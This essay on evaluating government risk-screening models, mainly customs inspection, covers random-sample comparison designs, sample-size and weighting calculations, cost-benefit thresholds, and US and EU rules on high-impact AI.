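The greatest weakness is the lack of data. Harcourt acknowledges in *Against Prediction* that police search records do not measure how much each group responds to policing, so he has to rely on conjecture. The statistician Cosma Shalizi concludes in *Harcourt contra divinationem* that in every controversial case there is no reason to think profiling helps. Without data on how groups respond, there is also no firm reason to think it raises crime. Harcourt's argument shows that a higher hit rate is compatible with more crime, but not how often the two occur together.

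### What a deterrence claim has to show

An agency that claims its screening model deters violations should show that they fell by a measure that doesn't depend on whom the model picks, such as random inspections or crimes reported by victims. Violations should have fallen more among the people or places the model screens than among similar ones it doesn't, without a matching rise in other offences or at other ports. The comparison group should get the same number of inspections, chosen another way. Otherwise the inspections themselves may explain the fall, since even random inspections would deter some people.

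Suppose the customs office applies its model to a random half of its importers and its old rules to the rest. If random checks then find violations in 0.8% of the first half's declarations and 1% of the second's, the model has deterred about 1,000 violations in 500,000 declarations. The office could reasonably add these to the model's incremental hits. But it would need about 20,000 random inspections in each half for that gap to be twice its standard error, and those would use 40,000 of the 50,000 inspections it can make in a year. Declared prices would be easier to use as a measure, because the office already has them for every shipment.

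## How to evaluate a screen that is already in use

An agency can evaluate a screening model while using it, as long as it chooses some inspections by other means and keeps complete records. The customs office in the running example can inspect 50,000 of its 1,000,000 declarations a year. As before, its model has a hit rate of 4%, its officers' old method 3% and a lottery 1%, but suppose that nobody there knows these rates yet.

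### Dividing up the inspections

The office could run this design for a year.

1. Before the year starts, managers write down what counts as a hit, how many inspections each method will get, and which result would lead them to change or drop the model.
2. A computer draws 12,000 declarations at random from the whole stream, including those that the model rates as safe.
3. A second lottery sends four in five of the remaining declarations to the model and one in five to officers using the old method. The other 38,000 inspections follow the same split, so the model picks 30,400 shipments and the officers pick 7,600.
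4. All 50,000 shipments go into a single queue. Inspectors don't know why a shipment is there, and they carry out the same checks on each one.
5. The office records a result for every shipment in the queue, including any that nobody opened, and publishes the counts for each method.

The second lottery has to divide the declarations as well as the inspections. If the officers could pick their 7,600 shipments from the whole stream, they would take only the most suspicious ones, and their hit rate would be higher than it would be over 50,000 inspections.

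| | Random | Old method | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations to choose from | 1,000,000 | 197,600 | 790,400 |
| Inspections | 12,000 | 7,600 | 30,400 |
| Expected hits | 120 | 228 | 1,216 |
| 95% range for the hit rate | 0.8% to 1.2% | 2.6% to 3.4% | 3.8% to 4.2% |

The model's hit rate is one percentage point higher than the officers', with a 95% range of about 0.6 to 1.4 points. Over a normal year of 50,000 inspections, that is between 280 and 720 more hits. The model's lift over random choice is 4, with a range of about 3.3 to 4.8.

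The random sample also measures recall, provided that the model scores every declaration and the office keeps the scores hidden from inspectors. The office can then count how many of the 120 violations in the sample the model would have flagged. If it would have flagged 24, its recall is 20%, with a range of 14% to 28%. The office can test any later model on the same 12,000 shipments, as researchers did with the IRS's random audits.

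The definition of a hit should cover only things that inspectors could find equally well in any shipment or passenger. The American airport study broke this rule by counting arrests, because officers called the police more readily for passengers they had flagged.

Inspectors may still guess that a dull-looking shipment was picked at random and hurry through it. The office can check for this by hiding harmless test items in some shipments from each group. Suppose inspectors find 90% of the test items in the model's shipments but only 60% in the random ones. If they find real violations at the same rates, the true hit rates are 4.4% and 1.7%, and the model's lift is 2.7 instead of the measured 4.

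Some of the chosen shipments will leave before anyone opens them. The office should count these as chosen but not inspected, and shouldn't replace them with more convenient ones, because the shipments that inspectors skip are unlikely to be typical.

### How many random inspections are enough

With n random inspections and a base rate of p, the 95% range for the estimate is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

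With 12,000 inspections and a base rate of 1%, the estimate is 1% plus or minus 0.18 points. The precision depends mostly on the number of hits. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its true value takes about 100 hits, which require more inspections when violations are rarer. The last column of the table is for an office with 1,000,000 shipments a year.

| Base rate | Expected hits in 12,000 inspections | 95% range with that many hits | Inspections needed to get within a fifth |
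|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 1,800 |
| 1% | 120 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 9,400 |
| 0.1% | 12 | 0.05% to 0.17% | 88,000 |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 0.0002% to 0.05% | 490,000 |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the office would have to open almost half of its shipments. With only 12,000 inspections, it would find nothing about 30% of the time. The chance of finding nothing in n inspections at base rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding nothing in 12,000 inspections therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000.

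An office that can't spare 12,000 inspections in one year could do 3,000 a year for four years. The combined estimate would be just as precise, but the office would be slow to notice a change, because each year's estimate would be based on 30 hits and have a margin of error of about a third either way.

### Threats too rare for random inspection

For bombs and other very rare threats, an agency can plant test cases, such as a dummy weapon in a container. If inspectors find 80 of 100 dummies, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 71% to 87%. If the agency plants 59 dummies and inspectors find them all, it can be 95% confident that they would find at least 95% of similar items.

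Testers should record whether the model flagged the shipment, whether officers opened it and whether they found the test item. In the ABC News uranium tests, the targeting worked but the scan failed, so anyone relying on a single pass-or-fail result would have wrongly blamed the targeting.

Planted cases can measure lift without a known base rate, because lift is recall divided by the share of all cases flagged. If the model flags 40 of 100 dummy shipments and 5% of all shipments, its lift for that kind of shipment is 8. But the testers choose the paperwork, and the model will do well if they copy the patterns it flags. They should work separately from the people who built the model and base some tests on smugglers caught by other means.

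Agencies also count proxy violations, like the stand-in threats in the American cargo figures. The extra hits make the estimate more precise, but it may not measure how well the screen finds real threats. A screen might have a lift of 10 for forged passports because forgers tend to buy one-way tickets with cash, yet be no more likely to flag an attacker with a genuine passport and a return ticket than anyone else. Proxies can also distort the work, since officers whose managers count forged passports will look for forged passports. The agency should report the proxy under its own name, never as "threats", and check whether the screen also does well on planted cases.

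### Stratified sampling

An office can get more out of its random inspections with stratified sampling, the method behind the weighted lottery for tax audits. Here the groups are bands of model score, and the weights follow the same rule:

estimated violations = sum over inspected cases of yᵢ / πᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if case i was a violation and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the chance of inspection that the office set for case i in advance.

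| Model score | Declarations | Inspections | Chance of inspection | Hits | Each hit counts as | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 50,000 | 40,000 | 80% | 1,600 | 1.25 | 2,000 |
| Middle | 150,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 75 | 40 | 75 | 3,000 |
| Lowest | 800,000 | 8,000 | 1 in 100 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | | 1,690 | | 10,000 |

Without the weights, the office would see a hit rate of 3.4% and might mistake it for the base rate, which is 1%. With them, it estimates 10,000 violations, with a range of about 8,300 to 11,700. This estimate is slightly more precise than one from 12,000 purely random inspections, although only 10,000 inspections went to shipments outside the model's top group. The design also meets the two conditions that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* sets for exact answers, because inspectors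 choose shipments by a lottery with known odds and every shipment has some chance of being opened.

Reweighting doesn't help much when threats are very rare among the shipments the model ranks low. Suppose there are 100 dangerous shipments a year, 90 of them in the model's top group. The office opens 80% of that group and finds 72. If it spreads its other 10,000 inspections evenly over the remaining 950,000 shipments, it will probably find nothing. That result is consistent with anything from 0 to about 285 dangerous shipments among them, so the 72 the office found could be anywhere from 19% to 80% of the total.

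### Learning while inspecting

Random inspections can improve the model as well as evaluate it. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues studied selective labels in lending in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019). In their example, a new bank makes a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. It starts with a fixed cut-off on a credit score that runs from 300 to 820, then trains a model on the results. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, the trained model's decisions were essentially useless, and a larger sample would not have fixed the problem.

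Some learning methods provably never recover from a cut-off that is too strict. Many methods change their rule only when it makes mistakes on the training data. If a bank lends only to people who repay, the data contain no mistakes, so the bank keeps rejecting everyone else.

Their remedy is an exploring rule, which gives every kind of case some chance of selection. The chance can be small, and the rule can be non-random, such as picking every n-th case. The American port units that examined every seventh container off a ship used such a rule, although a smuggler who worked out the pattern could avoid inspection.

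Kilbertus and colleagues warn that the office may have to collect a lot of data under a poor rule before it can learn a good one, and that reweighting can make the estimates unstable, as it did with the tax audits. They suggest updating the rule in rounds and exploring only where the model's predictions are uncertain. A customs office would then always open the highest-scoring shipments and choose at random which of the others to open.

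How long the office should keep exploring depends on how much it values later results. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives the best rule for a single kind of case with an unknown success rate. If the decision-maker values early results more than later ones, the best rule starts lenient, becomes stricter as results come in, and stops selecting for good once the evidence is bad enough. If later results count as much as early ones, the best rule never reduces the chance of selection to zero.

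Suppose a new kind of shipment starts to arrive, at 1,000 a year. The office thinks there is a 90% chance that 1% of them are violations and a 10% chance that 20% are, which averages 2.9%. Its other inspections find violations 4% of the time, so a model that maximizes the expected result of only the next inspection would never select the new kind. Opening 50 of them would find, on average, about half a violation fewer than 50 of the usual inspections. But if the rate is really 20%, those 50 will turn up about 10 violations, and opening the other 950 will find about 150 more than the usual inspections would. Since there is a 10% chance of that, the average gain is about 15 violations. If the 50 inspections find nothing, the office can stop, having lost little.

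Wei assumes that the success rate never changes, which makes it safer to stop exploring for good than it would be at a port. In country T, a model that had stopped checking the new main supplier would have missed its rise. A customs office therefore has good reason to keep exploring, whether or not it discounts the future.

### When police can't search at random

Police generally need a reason to stop someone, so they can't copy the customs design, but they can withhold some of the software's flags. Suppose a plate-reader system produces 1,000 alerts, and a computer secretly withholds 200 at random and sends the other 800 to patrols. Officers find contraband in 40 of the 800 vehicles (5%). Through their ordinary methods, they also find contraband in 2 of the 200 vehicles whose alerts were withheld (1%).

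At that rate, ordinary methods would have produced 8 of the 40 hits, so the software added about 32, with a range of roughly 16 to 48. The force should exempt the most urgent alerts, such as one for a car carrying an abducted child, so the results would apply only to the other alerts. This design measures incremental hits but not the base rate or recall. It works only if officers record which stops began with an alert, and the Border Patrol's practice of leaving tips out of police reports would prevent that.

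### Putting delay and harm into the comparison

A comparison of hits alone treats the time of innocent people as free. To include it, an agency needs three values: b, the benefit of a hit, w, the staff cost of an inspection, and h, the harm to an innocent person whom officers inspect. An inspection with a chance p of finding a violation is worthwhile if

p × b > w + (1 − p) × h

which means that p must be greater than (w + h) / (b + h).

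Suppose a hit is worth $6,000 to the customs office, an inspection costs $50 in staff time, and a delay costs an honest importer $150. An inspection is then worthwhile only if it has at least a 3.3% chance of a hit. The table applies these values to 50,000 inspections under each method.

| | Model | Old method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Benefit of hits | $12.0m | $9.0m | $3.0m |
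| Staff cost | $2.5m | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Cost to honest importers | $7.2m | $7.3m | $7.4m |
| Net value | $2.3m | −$0.8m | −$6.9m |

If the office left out the cost to importers, all three methods would appear to pay for themselves, even random inspection. People will disagree about the $150 figure, but the office can report the values at which the conclusion changes. Below about $134 per delay, both the model and the old method are worthwhile. Between $134 and $198, only the model is worthwhile, and above $198 neither is.

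A model can make money on average and still lose money on its marginal picks. If its 10,000 lowest-ranked picks have a hit rate of 2%, they lose an average of $77 each, and the office would save about $770,000 by not making them.

An agency can report how many fruitless searches it carries out for each hit, since few people would accept a monetary value for the harm of a strip-search. US Customs's hit rates for air passengers in fiscal 1997 and 1998 work out to about 32 fruitless pat-downs per pat-down hit, 3 fruitless strip-searches per strip-search hit and 2 fruitless X-rays per X-ray hit. An agency should give these figures separately for each group of travellers, because US Customs's overall averages hid how often it X-rayed Black women without finding anything. It should also count how often it stops the same innocent person, since a model that flags a driver once will probably flag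 the same driver again.

### Objections

In the first design, the 12,000 random inspections find 120 violations, compared with 480 at the model's average hit rate. The office therefore loses at most 360 hits, or 18% of its usual 2,000. The actual loss is smaller because the random inspections replace the model's lowest-ranked picks. The officers' share loses about 76 more hits if the old method is worse, and none if it isn't. With 3,000 random inspections a year, the loss is at most 90 hits a year, or 4.5%. In the simulations on African customs records, the gains from exploration made up for the losses.

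Failing to evaluate a screen can also cost an agency money. According to GAO, TSA tried out its behaviour detection programme at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004, but only to see whether it was workable. TSA introduced the programme at 42 airports in fiscal 2007, and by fiscal 2010 was spending about $200 million a year on it. In November 2012 it estimated that it would need three more years before it could begin to report whether the programme was effective. Three more years at the fiscal 2010 rate would cost about $600 million.

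**Secrecy.** As with the Border Patrol's plate readers, the agency can publish national totals and show more sensitive figures, such as those for individual ports, only to a cleared auditor. A smuggler gains little from knowing that every shipment has some chance of inspection. Recall is also sensitive, because a smuggler who thought the chance of getting caught was 50% might be encouraged to learn that it was 20%.

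Random inspection raises a fairness concern because it subjects people to scrutiny without any suspicion. At a base rate of 1%, 99 in 100 of the people inspected at random have done nothing wrong, compared with 96 in 100 of the people the model picks. Replacing 12,000 of the model's picks with random ones therefore adds at most 360 innocent importers, and it spreads the burden more evenly. This argument holds for opening a box or checking documents, but not for strip-searches, where an agency should compare methods only among people it already has legal grounds to search.

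### What current rules require

In the United States, the main rule for federal agencies is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Crime forecasting, tracking private vehicles over time, facial recognition in public places and detecting benefit fraud are all presumed to be high-impact.

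Agencies must test such a system before they deploy it, monitor it afterwards and offer people a human review. They must also write an impact assessment that describes the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". This is the closest OMB comes to requiring a comparison group, but it falls well short of that. An independent reviewer can come from the same agency, and the agency can support its claim with "qualitative analysis", so a manager's opinion that the software works better than the old method might be enough.

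The rule has other gaps. It covers only federal agencies, so it applies to the Border Patrol but not to county deputies who make stops at the Border Patrol's request. It exempts national security systems and small pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices. It also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so it would apparently not cover the cargo scoring system that GAO described in 2012, whose weights were set by hand, although that system raises the same questions as a trained model.

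Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 of them what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified their systems or still had work to finish, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline.

The European Union's AI Act covers more organisations but starts later. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk policing, border and benefit systems to 2 December 2027. A system already in use before that date has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A European police force could therefore run an existing screen for almost four more years before these duties applied.

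Statewatch's *Annex I* lists the policing and border uses that count as high-risk, including assessing whether a person is likely to offend and whether someone entering a country poses a security risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page adds systems that decide who can receive essential public benefits. Customs screening is mostly excluded, because under the European Union's *Recital 59*, systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities shouldn't count as high-risk law enforcement tools. A fraud model like DATE would probably fall under that exception. The exact boundaries are unsettled, and the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May.

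Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, developers of systems that do qualify must test them before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which matches the first step of the customs design. Testing in real conditions is optional, and a developer could meet the rule with a back-test. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, agencies that use a system must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months, but a random sample that takes four years to build would need much longer records. Police don't have to pass sensitive operational data to developers or regulators when they report problems.

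Neither OMB nor the EU requires a comparison group. In Britain, DWP goes further and compares its Universal Credit model with a random sample that officials can't tell apart from the model's picks. The British government has promised a legal framework for police facial recognition, and could include a similar test in it. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring high-risk systems by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to ask every agency for its hits and inspections alongside those of a random sample or the method that the system replaced.
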